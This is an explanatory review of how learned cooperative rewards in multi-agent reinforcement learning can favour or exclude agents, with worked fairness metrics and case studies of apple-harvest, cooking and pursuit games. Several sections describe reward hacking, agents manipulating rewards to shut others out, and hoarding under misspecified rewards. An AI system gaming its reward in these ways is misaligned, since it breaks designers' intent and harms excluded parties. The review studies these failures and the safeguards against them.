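# How learned cooperative rewards can favour some agents or exclude others, and the safeguards against it

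## What a learned cooperative reward is, and what it means to favour or exclude

A learned cooperative reward is a training signal meant to make several artificial agents act for the good of their group. It comes from data or another learning system rather than a formula written by a designer. Such rewards are used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers want them because agents that each pursue their own gain often ruin what they share. But any reward for the group's good gives some weight to each agent's share of it, even if nobody chose the weights. Some agents can get most of the benefit and others none, while the group as a whole looks well off.

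### Agents, returns and a field of apples

An agent is a learner that acts in a shared environment and receives a number, its reward, after each step. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each action, and it learns by adjusting that rule. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, one full run of the environment. Many algorithms discount later rewards so that they count for a little less. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sets out these definitions in full.

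Much of the research uses a game from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), or one derived from it. The original game models fisheries and pastures. Agents move around a grid and collect apples. At each step, a missing apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 10% if there are more than four, 5% for three or four, 1% for one or two, and zero if there are none. If agents strip an area bare, no more apples grow there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. In the variant used in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), the apples grow in separate patches. Once an agent eats the last apple in a patch, no more grow there for anyone, even if other patches still have apples.

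Agents in the original game can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps. A hit does not directly reward or penalize either agent.

Perolat and colleagues let each agent learn from its own rewards alone. The harvest stayed healthy for roughly the first 900 episodes, but then the agents became so good at picking apples that they exhausted the stock about 500 steps into the episode. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as they had while moving at random. Harvests recovered from around episode 1,500, but only because the agents had learned to knock one another out with a beam, so fewer were picking at any one time. With the beam switched off, the agents' policies were much less sustainable. This is a small simulation with simple learners, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that most test environments in the field are similar toy problems.

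### The dilemma, and the case for a group-minded reward

The apple game is a social dilemma because each agent gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. The structure is easier to see with two agents, one tree and two choices. The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives A's apples first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B strips the tree |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
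| **A strips the tree** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by stripping the tree (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both strip it and get 1 each. Researchers label the four payoffs R for mutual cooperation (3 here), T for the temptation to defect (5), S for the sucker's payoff (0) and P for mutual defection (1). Du and colleagues' formal definition requires that R exceed both P and S, that 2R exceed T + S, and that there be at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S), both of which are present in this table. In the apple game itself, the entries are the expected returns of whole policies, which researchers estimate by running the game many times.

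One remedy is to change the reward each agent learns from. A simple version gives each agent (1 − β) times its own reward plus β times the group's average reward, with β between 0 and 1. In the table, if B holds back, A now receives 3 for holding back and 5 − 2.5β for stripping the tree, so A earns more by holding back once β exceeds 0.8. If B strips the tree, A receives 2.5β for holding back and 1 for stripping it too, so A earns more by holding back once β exceeds 0.4. When β is above 0.8, holding back is therefore the better choice for both agents, whatever the other does.

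Suppose β is 1, and A picks all five apples on the tree while B picks none. Both still receive the same training reward of 2.5, so a test for favouritism has to look at the game's own rewards as well as the training rewards.

A designer can work out the right β by hand for a two-by-two table, but hand-written rewards often fail to balance individual and group interests in larger environments with shocks and many agents. This is the usual argument for learning the reward instead.

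### Four ways to obtain one

A program can infer a cooperative reward from ranked behaviour. It scores recorded runs by how well the group fared, then fits a reward function that gives better runs a higher total. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) did this in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* for two agents around a single apple tree, scoring runs by how well the group withstood disruption.

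The ranking can also come from human labellers, who compare pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. A model then learns a reward that fits their choices. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, warn that such labels are often noisy for groups of agents, because it is hard to isolate what one agent added to a joint success.

A learning planner or the agents themselves can also give rewards during training. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) trained a planner that observes the players' actions and rewards or penalises them to increase the sum of their rewards. Du and colleagues review methods in which agents reward one another.

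Most recently, language models have begun to write rewards as code from a plain description of the desired behaviour. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) advocates this approach. Urgun and Gungor had a model write candidate programs for a two-agent cooking game, trained agents on each, and kept the program whose agents earned the highest team return.

### Putting numbers on favouring and exclusion

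A reward favours an agent if training on it gives that agent more than a stated fair standard allows. It excludes an agent or group if they have no access to a resource, a partner, or a say in the reward. Lack of a partner or a say has to be counted directly, but exclusion from a resource shows up in returns. Measurement therefore starts with each agent's return, since the group total doesn't show how returns are divided.

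The lowest return in the group is the plainest summary. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it among the popular fairness measures, under the name of minimum welfare. The Gini index, borrowed from the study of income, summarises the whole spread. It adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents and divides by the size of the pie:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n² R̄)

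Here Rᵢ is the return of agent i, n is the number of agents and R̄ is their average return. G is zero when all agents have the same return. If four agents have returns of 20, 14, 8 and 6, the gaps between pairs are 6, 12, 14, 6, 8 and 2, which add up to 48. The formula counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 96. The average return is 12, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 12 = 384, and G is 0.25.

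| Returns of four agents | Total | Lowest return | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 | 12 | 0 |
| 20, 14, 8, 6 | 48 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 16, 16, 16, 0 | 48 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 48, 0, 0, 0 | 48 | 0 | 0.75 |

The second and third rows have the same Gini index, but in one of them every agent receives some return, while in the other three agents share equally and the fourth gets nothing. An auditor who looked only at the index would miss this exclusion, so audits should also report the lowest return.

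The index has a maximum of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 for four agents and 0.5 for two, so values from groups of different sizes are not comparable. It also breaks down when the average return is near zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator for that reason, but this does not help when penalties make returns negative.

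Urgun and Gungor use a related index that runs from 0 to 1 for any group size and allows negative numbers. They apply it only to the extra rewards, because their programs set these separately for each agent and can make them unequal, while the agents share the reward for a finished soup. In a kitchen where the two agents had to pass ingredients to each other, the imbalance in extra rewards fell substantially over the search while the team's return rose from 32 to 103. It is unclear whether the more even rewards caused the improvement, because the later reward programs also differed in other ways.

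A low Gini index does not guarantee a good outcome either. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) compared a learned allocator with a rule of equal shares in simulated games with a shared pool. The pool lasted 32 rounds on average under equal shares and 271 under the learned allocator, though the learned allocator's results had a very wide spread.

It also matters whether the same agent earns the most every time. Perolat and colleagues ran twelve agents of equal ability on maps with walled regions, where the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples. That early lead eventually faded when the regions were alike, but when one region had denser apples, the other agents never caught up. Two groups can have the same Gini index in every episode even if the top earner rotates in one group and stays the same in the other. Only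 the second group has a favourite, which can be detected by averaging each agent's return over many episodes before computing the index.

The last criterion, anonymity, applies to the objective rather than to its results. An objective is anonymous if swapping the agents' identities leaves the value of an outcome unchanged. In symbols, W(σ(v)) = W(v), where v is the list of returns, σ is any reordering of it, and W is the welfare function, which turns the list into one number to be maximised. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) makes anonymity one of four axioms for a fair objective. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the matching condition for rewards given to individuals, which is that relabelling the agents should relabel their rewards in the same way and change nothing else. A simple test is to give the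 reward function the same scene twice, with two agents swapped the second time, and check whether their rewards swap too.

Anonymity is a weak guarantee, however. It rules out an objective that counts agent 1's apples double, but it still allows the bottom row of the table, because the plain sum of returns is anonymous and gives all four rows the same value. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats anonymity as a minimal requirement and cautions that the sum may not ensure fair outcomes.

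### Why a gap in returns is not yet favouritism

Perolat and colleagues also ran a version in which only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. That agent learned to hold a territory and drive the others out, and it collected more apples than they did. The reward did not single out any agent, but this one could exclude the others because only it could fire the beam.

Agents often differ in their abilities, in what they can see, or in the role they play. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bases impartiality on the "equal treatment of equals", and the survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that work in this line assumes all users are identical. When agents are not identical, someone has to decide which differences may affect how they are treated. One option is to consider what each agent contributes.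 Under the symmetry axiom in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, two agents who add equally to every possible coalition should receive equal payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which studies dilemmas among unequal agents, reports its results separately for each type of agent, so that readers can see any gap between types.

Judged by equal shares, the earlier returns of 20, 14, 8 and 6 favour the first two agents. If the standard is a minimum of five apples each, every agent meets it. If the standard is reward in proportion to contribution, the returns can't be judged until the contributions are measured. Equal returns can also mislead. In Clean-up, another common test game, apples grow only if some agents spend time clearing a polluted river. If a cleaner and a picker end with the same number of apples, the Gini index is zero, even though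 only one of them spent time cleaning, which earns no apples itself.

A claim of favouritism needs a stated standard. It also needs a comparison with the same agents trained in the same environment on a different reward, over enough runs to average out luck. If an agent leads by the same margin under both rewards, its lead probably comes from its abilities or its position.

### Three causes behind the same numbers

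Suppose the comparison shows that the reward caused the four agents to end up with 16, 16, 16 and 0. This could have happened in at least three ways.

The first is misspecification, a gap between what the reward measures and what its designers want. Perhaps they rewarded the number of apples left on the trees, and training raised that number most easily by teaching a fourth agent never to eat. The designers need not have intended to exclude it. Urgun and Gungor describe agents that hoard resources under badly specified rewards and contribute nothing to the shared task. When agents exploit such a gap without altering the reward itself, this is usually called reward hacking, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) defines as the exploitation of unintended shortcuts in the reward or the environment.

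Manipulation means changing the reward to one's own advantage. For example, agent 1 might learn to reward agents 2 and 3 for keeping agent 4 away from the trees. A labeller could also manipulate the reward by misreporting which behaviour is better. In one of the incentive methods that Du and colleagues review, the agent giving the incentives adjusts them to serve its own objective. This can lead to cooperation, but the objective itself does not protect agents that the incentive-giver does not need.

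Finally, whoever controls the training may have chosen the result, for instance by leaving agent 4's return out of the objective. This is not always improper, since an operator may have good reason to put some agents first. A reward that explicitly singles out particular agents fails the anonymity test. A subtler one might give more reward for apples in the corner where agent 1 always starts, which has much the same effect without referring to any agent.

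An investigator cannot tell these causes apart from returns alone. To check for misspecification, they would compare what the reward measures with what the designers said they wanted. Evidence of manipulation would be in the records of who rewarded whom or who labelled what, and evidence of a deliberate choice would be in the objective and the decisions of the people who set it. A bias can also have more than one cause, as when it starts by accident and a controller notices it and deliberately leaves it in place because it suits them.

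## How a reward is learned from ranked behaviour, and where favouritism can enter

To find out why a reward left one agent with nothing, an investigator has to work back through the steps that produced the reward. The study of two agents around an apple tree is good practice for this because Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) built its reward in stages that a reader can follow by hand. They first published the study as *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, and they use "cooperative resilience" to mean a group's ability to withstand a disruption and recover from it.

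### From random runs to a ranking

The world is an 8-by-8 grid with two agents and one tree of 16 apples. Both agents can see the whole grid. The researchers recorded 500 runs of 1,000 steps in which the agents acted at random. Halfway through each run, a disruption removed apples from the tree with a fixed probability but always left at least one so the run could continue.

Each run then received a resilience score. Four indicators go into it: how much the agents eat, how many apples are available, how unequal their consumption is, and how long they wait between apples. The scoring method comes from Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*. It compares each indicator's curve over time in the disrupted run with a reference curve for the same group without the disruption. One ratio, f, covers the stretch from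 the disruption to the worst point, and is the area under the disrupted curve divided by the area under the reference curve. Another, r, does the same from the worst point to the end. The score for one indicator is

ρₖ = (t₀ + f·t₁ + r·t₂) / (t₀ + t₁ + t₂)

where t₀ is the number of steps before the disruption, and t₁ and t₂ are the lengths of the two stretches after it. Suppose the disruption comes at step 500, the worst point at step 600 and the end at step 1,000. If the indicator runs at 60% of its reference level while things get worse and at 90% during the recovery, the score is (500 + 60 + 360) / 1,000 = 0.92. A group that carries on as if nothing had happened scores 1.

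The 2024 paper requires indicators for which higher is always better. Inequality and waiting time are better when they are low, so they have to be inverted first. Suppose the Gini index of consumption is 0.1 without the disruption and 0.2 with it. Measured as equality (one minus the index), this is a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, a ratio of 0.89. If the index isn't inverted, the ratio is 2, and a doubling of inequality registers as a large improvement. The group's follow-up, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem by using an index of equality and an index of satiation.

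The 2025 paper defines f and r as the area under the ratio of the two curves. By that definition, an undisturbed group in the example above would score 170.5, but the paper says such a group scores 1. The printed formula presumably omits a division by the length of each stretch. Anyone auditing a learned reward should therefore ask for the code as well as the paper.

The last step combines the four scores into one with the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

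ρ = 4 / (1/ρ₁ + 1/ρ₂ + 1/ρ₃ + 1/ρ₄)

A single low score lowers the harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. The 2024 paper used the harmonic mean so that a group could not make up for failure on one indicator with success on the others. It then ranked the 500 runs by their harmonic means.

### Fitting a reward to the ranking

An agent learns from a reward at every step, and a single score for a whole run is of little use for that. So the researchers fitted a function R(s; θ), with adjustable parameters θ, that gives a reward for each state s of the grid. The fitting adjusts θ until runs with higher resilience scores tend to have higher total rewards.

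They tried two ways of measuring how far a given θ falls short. Both take a pair of runs, i and j, in which i ranks higher, and look at the gap between their totals, d = Gᵢ − Gⱼ. A margin loss demands that the better run win by at least some amount δ. In its usual form it is

max(0, δ − d)

The probabilistic loss treats the ranking as a set of choices between pairs of runs. The probability that run i is preferred to run j is modelled as exp(Gᵢ) / (exp(Gᵢ) + exp(Gⱼ)). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which equals log(1 + exp(−d)), where d = Gᵢ − Gⱼ.

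| Gap d between the totals | Margin loss (δ = 1) | Probabilistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (wrong order) | 1.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 |

Once the better run's total is ahead by δ, the margin loss stops widening the gap, while the probabilistic loss keeps widening it by smaller and smaller amounts. In some versions δ is 1 for all pairs, and in others it is the difference between the two resilience scores. With the second choice, a pair scoring 0.9 and 0.3 needs a gap of 0.6, but a pair scoring 0.62 and 0.60 needs only 0.02, so near-ties have little influence on the result.

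Neither loss contains a term for individual agents, so the only information about fairness used in the fitting is the order of the runs, which came from the score. If people rank the runs instead, false reports by labellers can also distort the order.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tried three forms for R: a weighted sum of hand-designed features, a linear function of the whole state, and a neural network. Combining these with different margins and ways of sampling pairs gave 27 configurations. They trained agents on each for 500 episodes with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In some runs, the two agents received only the inferred reward, which was the same for both. In others, they received a hybrid reward, which added a reward for the apples each agent ate itself.

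The resilience score alone was a poor guide to the best configuration, because several rewards fitted with the probabilistic loss produced highly resilient groups that looked after the apples but hardly ate any. The researchers therefore looked for high resilience, high cumulative reward, few episodes in which the last apple disappeared, and little variation between episodes. A hybrid with hand-designed features and the margin loss did best. The added criteria were sensible, but all four describe the pair of agents together, so a reward that served one agent much better than the other could still have been chosen.

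### What the hybrid reward achieved

The researchers tested the winner over 500 episodes of up to 5,000 steps with three disruptions. Apples vanished at step 1,250, regrowth slowed temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random between steps 3,750 and 3,900. Of these disruptions, the recorded runs had included only the removal of apples. The researchers compared the winner with random agents, PPO agents rewarded only for eating, and QMIX, which trains agents together on an estimate of the team's value.

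Agents trained on the hybrid reward ate the last apple in 66 of the 500 episodes (13.2%), a much lower rate than with the other methods. They also ate more on average and kept the tree alive longer than agents using any other method. Their resilience scores were significantly higher than those of the random and ordinary PPO agents, but not significantly higher than those of the QMIX agents.

A larger test used four agents and three trees on a 16-by-16 grid, with a reward fitted to 400 new random runs. This time, a tree disappeared permanently once the agents had stripped it. The figures below, except those in the last column, are averages over 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps.

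| Training | Resilience score | Apples eaten | Steps before the episode ended | Episodes in which the last apple was eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward | 0.889 | 22.93 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| PPO, reward for eating only | 0.814 | 16.74 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| Random actions | 0.274 | 14.51 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

The gains over ordinary PPO in apples and episode length were statistically significant, but the gain in resilience was not, even though the reward was fitted to resilience. However, 50 episodes with widely varying scores are a weak test.

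The method helps a group avoid ruining its apple supply, at least in two small simulations, but it is much less clear how the benefits were divided. In the two-agent test, one agent roamed widely while the other stayed near the right-hand edge and harvested with little movement. The researchers describe these as complementary roles, which may well be right. But the main comparison averages consumption over both agents, so it does not show whether the roaming agent ate as much as the other.

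The paper acknowledges that the learned reward depends on the chosen metric, and that other settings may need other indicators. It also notes that agents never receive the resilience score in training, so the method is not directly circular. However, the same score both ranks the original runs and grades the trained agents, which is a problem for detecting favouritism. If the score leaves out something that matters to one agent, the omission affects both the reward and the test of that reward. The paper's stated limitations concern the narrow range of tests, the cost of data, and the assumptions that the evaluator can see everything and knows when a disruption starts. They do not mention manipulation of the reward or human oversight.

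### Leaving out an indicator

The analysis below uses invented numbers to show how the study's method could produce favouritism. The study was not designed to produce it, and its results do not demonstrate any.

Suppose that, in a run with an early disruption, a group scores 0.9 each for consumption, apples available and waiting time, but only 0.3 for equality. The harmonic mean is 4 / (3/0.9 + 1/0.3) = 0.6. If the designers drop the equality indicator, the mean rises to 0.9.

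A higher score for the unequal run does harm only if it changes the ranking, because the reward is fitted to the ranking alone. Another run might score 0.8 on all four indicators. With equality included, it beats the unequal run by 0.8 to 0.6. Without equality, it loses by 0.8 to 0.9, so the reward is fitted to give the unequal run the higher total. The agents then learn from a reward that ranks the wrong run higher, even if every later stage works perfectly.

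The harmonic mean offers less protection here than it seems to, because it penalises a low score on any one indicator rather than a poor outcome for any one agent. The 2024 method merges the agents' curves into one group curve before making any comparison. If a disruption raises one agent's consumption from 10 apples to 14 and cuts the other's from 10 to 6, the group still eats 20, and the consumption score is 1. Equality is the indicator designed to detect this shift, so losing it would weaken the protection more than losing any other indicator.

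There can still be honest reasons to change which agents an indicator counts. In the 2025 study, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues put a greedy bot among the players and found that equality fell slightly when players could communicate. They think this was probably because the players restricted the bot's access to apples. If an indicator counts the bot, a group will score lower for defending its trees. A designer might reasonably leave the bot out, but leaving out an ordinary agent would remove that agent's losses from the measure of fairness. An auditor therefore needs to know which agents each indicator covers, as well as which indicators are used.

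### Comparing the group with itself

A resilience score measures change, so it indicates little about how fair the group was to begin with. According to the 2024 paper, the reference behaviour need not be ideal.

Suppose four agents eat 16, 16, 16 and 0 apples without disruption. The Gini index is 0.25, so equality is 0.75. If a disruption cuts the harvest to 12, 12, 12 and 0, equality is still 0.75. The ratio of the two equality values is 1, so the group gets a perfect score for equality even though the fourth agent eats nothing in either case.

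If the members of another group eat 12 apples each when undisturbed, but 12, 10, 10 and 8 after a disruption, the group's equality falls from 1 to 0.925, so it scores below 1. This indicator therefore ranks the group that starves one of its members above the group that feeds them all. The formula also gives full credit for every step before the disruption, however the agents treated one another then.

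This may not matter much with two random agents of equal ability, since neither is likely to go without food in run after run. The risk is greater when the recorded runs come from agents that differ in ability or have already learned to guard territory.

Scoring every group against a shared reference would help. The 2025 study did this because its groups of people and of language-model agents already behaved differently without any disruption, which made scores based on their own references hard to compare. It took a typical value for each of its four kinds of group and used the median of the four as the reference for all of them. If a shared reference for equality were 0.95, the group that excludes its fourth agent would get a ratio of 0.79 and the more even group 0.97, which is the right order. But a median of observed groups describes what is normal among them, so if most of them exclude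 an agent, the reference will reflect that exclusion. A designer who wants to protect every agent has to choose a standard directly, such as a minimum number of apples for each agent, and score runs against it.

### Giving each agent its own weight

The reward that won the comparison is a weighted sum of six features: the number of apples left, each agent's distance to the nearest apple, the asymmetry between those two distances, and the density of apples around each agent. Distance and density have a separate weight for each agent, and these weights need not be equal.

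Suppose the reward has only two features, one for each agent, which measure how close that agent is to the apples. Higher values mean closer. In one scene the agents have values of 4 and 1, and in another 1 and 4. With equal weights of 1, both scenes are worth 5. With weights of 2 and 1, the first is worth 2×4 + 1×1 = 9 and the second 2×1 + 1×4 = 6. Swapping the agents changes the value when the weights are unequal, so that reward fails the anonymity test.

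Both agents receive this same inferred reward during training. Agent 2 gets 9 when its partner is near the apples and it is far away, but only 6 when the positions are reversed. It can therefore learn to give way to its partner while its training reward stays high. In the hybrid version, Agent 2 also receives a reward for eating, which draws it back towards the tree, and the outcome depends on which incentive is stronger.

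This can happen unintentionally. In a limited number of random runs, agent 1 may have been near the apples more often when the group did well, and the fitting would give it a larger weight because of that coincidence. One simple precaution is to add a copy of every recorded run with the agents' labels swapped. If the score ignores identities, each copy has the same score as its original, and the data no longer contain a reason to prefer either agent. A stricter solution is to force the matching weights to be equal.

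Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues did not deliberately use the asymmetry feature to give any agent an advantage. Its fitted weight was negative, and the effect of that depends on how the feature is defined. If it is the size of the difference between the two agents' distances to food, a negative weight discourages scenes in which one agent is much nearer to food, which should work against exclusion. If it is a signed difference, agent 1's distance minus agent 2's, a negative weight favours one of the agents.

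A person can read six weights and ask why two of them differ, though this review has limits. A neural network has no single weight for each agent, so an auditor must instead test it by swapping the agents in many scenes.

### Reward programs that pay each agent separately

The inferred reward gives both agents the same number, and favouritism has to work through what raises that number. A reward program written by a language model can be more direct. In the cooking game used by Urgun and Gungor, agent i learns from

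r̃ᵢ = r_team + λrᵢ

where r_team is the reward that both agents share for delivering a soup, rᵢ is the extra reward that the program sets for agent i, and λ is a fixed scale. The extra rewards are there to guide learning, since a soup takes many steps and the agents otherwise hear nothing until they deliver one.

A reward program can favour an agent without referring to that agent in its code. For example, if only one agent in a kitchen can reach the onions, and the program gives 3 points for fetching an onion and nothing for carrying a plate, that agent collects all the extra reward.

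Adding an extra reward does not change which behaviour is best for the task if the extra equals the discounted change in a fixed score for each state. Urgun and Gungor cite this classic result but do not restrict the language model to rewards of that kind. Before training, their software checks that a program takes the right inputs, gives the same output every time, keeps its rewards within bounds and copes with missing data. It does not check for anonymity. A swap test would be easy to add, but it would need to exchange the agents' positions along with their labels, since the two sides of a kitchen may differ.

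The model wrote four programs in each of two generations. The researchers trained new agents on each valid program for 21 iterations, measured the results and reported them back to the model before it wrote the next batch. One of the measurements is payoff imbalance:

Δ = Σ |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| / ((n − 1) Σ |Sₘ| + ε)

Sᵢ is agent i's discounted total of extra rewards. The sum in the numerator covers each pair of agents once, the sum in the denominator covers all n agents, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two agents have totals of 9 and 3, the imbalance is 6/12 = 0.5. Totals of 6 and 6 give 0, and totals of 12 and 0 give 1.

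The formula ignores signs in its denominator, so penalties of −9 and −3 give 0.5, just as rewards of 9 and 3 do, although the agent with the larger penalty is now worse off. Like the Gini index, it can also give the same score whether or not one agent receives nothing. Totals of 20, 14, 8 and 6 and totals of 16, 16, 16 and 0 both give one third.

Urgun and Gungor also report incentive alignment, the correlation between the agents' extra rewards from step to step. It rose in three of their four kitchens. This is good for coordination, but it doesn't show that the agents are treated evenly. If one agent receives 1, 0 and 2 points over three steps and its partner receives 10, 0 and 20, their rewards are perfectly correlated, but their imbalance, ignoring discounting, is 27/33, or about 0.82.

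The model receives the imbalance figure as feedback, but the search selects programs only by the team's return. If one program earned the team 105 points with an imbalance of 0.9 and another earned 103 with an imbalance of 0.1, the search would keep the first. Urgun and Gungor separate the two measures so that the search stays tied to the real task and doesn't improve a diagnostic for its own sake. This is a reasonable defence against reward hacking, but it also means that fairness can influence only what the model proposes next, not which program the search keeps.

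The search improved performance on the task. Between the default reward and the second generation, the average team return rose from 13 to 153 in a kitchen with a circular corridor, and from 148 to 188 in a cramped one. However, the experiments do not include a search without the diagnostic feedback, so the feedback may not be what evened out the rewards in the kitchen with hand-offs. The model might have produced even rewards without it, because making a soup in that kitchen requires both agents to learn their part.

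That last point limits how widely the result applies. In this game, each agent gets the full reward for every soup, so an uneven program mainly gives one agent poor guidance, which lowers the team's return if that agent fails to learn. In the apple game, however, agents keep what they pick. A program could teach three agents to harvest and a fourth to stay away, and selection by team return would keep that program if it increased the total harvest.

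## How maximising the group total can leave some agents with nothing

A reward for the total harvest can leave an agent with nothing even when it counts every agent correctly. Suppose three agents can reach either of two outcomes:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum of all three | Sum without agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome X** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Outcome Y** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 12 |

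Both sums are higher for X than for Y, so maximising either one leaves agent 3 with nothing, but for different reasons. The full sum counts agent 3's apples the same as everyone else's, and it is higher for X because the other two agents gain 8 apples between them while agent 3 loses 6. The sum without agent 3 leaves out that loss.

If Y gave each agent 7 apples, the full sum would switch to favouring Y, 21 to 20, while the partial sum would still favour X, 20 to 14. Only the full sum passes the anonymity test. If agent 2 were the one left with nothing under X, the full sum would still be 20, but the partial sum would drop to 10. A welfare function based only on the lowest return would favour Y.

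Maximising the group's total reward favours excluding an agent only where leaving that agent out makes the total bigger. In a game where agents collect apples for reward, this can happen when somebody has to do a job that yields no apples, or when fewer pickers give the trees more time to regrow. If the only difference is which agent gets the apples, the total stays the same and chance decides who gets them.

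### Five agents rewarded for the group's apples

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mostly study a reward for influencing what other agents do. In an appendix, they try the simpler idea of rewarding agents for the group's success.

They put five agents in Clean-up, the river-clearing game, where an agent can't pick while it cleans. An apple is worth 1 to the agent that collects it. Agents can also fire a beam that costs the shooter 1 and fines the target 50. Agent k learned from

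rₖ = eₖ + η Σᵢ≠ₖ eᵢ

where eₖ is the agent's own reward from the game and the sum covers the other four agents. At η = 0, an agent learns only from its own reward, and above 1 it gets more for another agent's apple than for its own. The researchers searched values of η from 0 to 2, along with learning rates and other settings, and 0.85 gave the best collective result.

The group collected more this way, but the division was extremely unequal. The search found no Clean-up solution with a collective return above 20 in which every agent's return was above zero. Agents trained only on their own rewards finished with a collective reward of 89, so 20 is a low threshold. Jaques and colleagues conclude that training on the group's reward converges on solutions in which some agents never receive any reward.

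One might expect the agents without apples to resist. Putting X and Y into the formula, with η at 0.85, shows why they may not:

| | Training reward in X | Training reward in Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents 1 and 2 (each)** | 10 + 0.85 × 10 = 18.5 | 6 + 0.85 × 12 = 16.2 |
| **Agent 3** | 0 + 0.85 × 20 = 17 | 6 + 0.85 × 12 = 16.2 |

Agent 3 has a higher training reward when it gets no apples, so training doesn't push it to move the group towards Y. With these invented numbers, this is true whenever η is above 0.75. Below that, agent 3 does better in Y and the other two do better in X, so their interests conflict again.

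It is less clear what happened in Clean-up itself, because Jaques and colleagues do not report what the agents without reward were doing. These agents may have been full-time cleaners, whose work made everyone else's harvest possible, or they may have failed to learn anything useful. Some may also have picked apples but finished at zero or below because of fines. The finding, reported in only a few lines about one small simulation, is good evidence that a cooperative reward can coexist with exclusion, but it can't show how often that happens.

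The same paper reports a related problem in Harvest, the apple-picking game without a river. In some runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the collective reward was very high because one fewer agent was stripping the trees. The researchers called this a spurious solution and discarded every run with it, as earlier work had done. They also reported a second score, the total multiplied by one minus the Gini index, on which Y scored 18 and X scored 13.3.

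### Three pursuers and one catch

Clean-up is a social dilemma, so conflict between the agents might partly explain the uneven returns there. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) looked for unfairness in a game where the whole team shares one goal.

Three pursuers chase an evader, which follows a fixed rule for steering away from them. A catch earns a reward of 50, and each step without one carries a small penalty. The researchers trained the pursuers for 125,000 episodes while lowering their speed from 1.2 to 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the evader. A pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone, but slower ones have to work together.

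When all three pursuers shared the reward for a catch, they kept up their success rate even at half the evader's speed, but when only the pursuer that made the catch was rewarded, success fell quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader. Going back to individual rewards to avoid favouritism would therefore make the pursuers much less successful at these speeds. It might not prevent favouritism either, since catches also became less evenly divided among agents trained on individual rewards between speeds of 0.9 and 0.6.

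But the shared reward concentrated the catches. At equal speed, one agent made most of the catches that involved a single pursuer, while the other two herded the evader towards it. The reward did not specify these roles, which emerged during training. The researchers tested the trained teams on 100 episodes for each of five random seeds.

Whether this is unfair depends on what a catch is worth to the agent that makes it. All three pursuers received the same training reward, so the herders lost nothing by that measure. Grupen and colleagues instead count each agent's own contribution to the team reward, which depends on who makes the catch. The herders would get nothing if the catcher kept the prey, but every pursuer would get some if the team shared it.

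Grupen and colleagues measure fairness by the mutual information between an agent's identity and its reward, written I(R; Z). It is zero when an agent's identity does not help predict its reward, and it rises as catches become tied to one particular agent. One weakness is that a team that never catches anything gets a perfect score, because all its members fail equally. Grupen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their unconstrained teams appeared fairer at low speeds partly because they were catching less.

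### What equal treatment cost the pursuers

To even out the catches, the researchers gave every pursuer the same policy parameters, a method they called Fair-E. This makes the joint policy equivariant, which means that swapping the positions of two pursuers swaps their actions and changes nothing else. In symbols, π(σs) = σπ(s), where s is the state of the game, σ is a reordering of the agents and π is the joint policy.

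The proof that this makes I(R; Z) zero takes three steps. First, identical parameters make the joint policy equivariant. Second, if the agents are also identical in everything that affects their performance, swapping two of them at the start swaps them in the ending without changing its probability. Third, if each starting arrangement is as likely as its swapped version, each agent has the same chance of each share of the reward. The guarantee therefore covers the average over many starts, and one agent can still make the catch in any given episode. The proof does not cover teams whose members differ in speed or eyesight.

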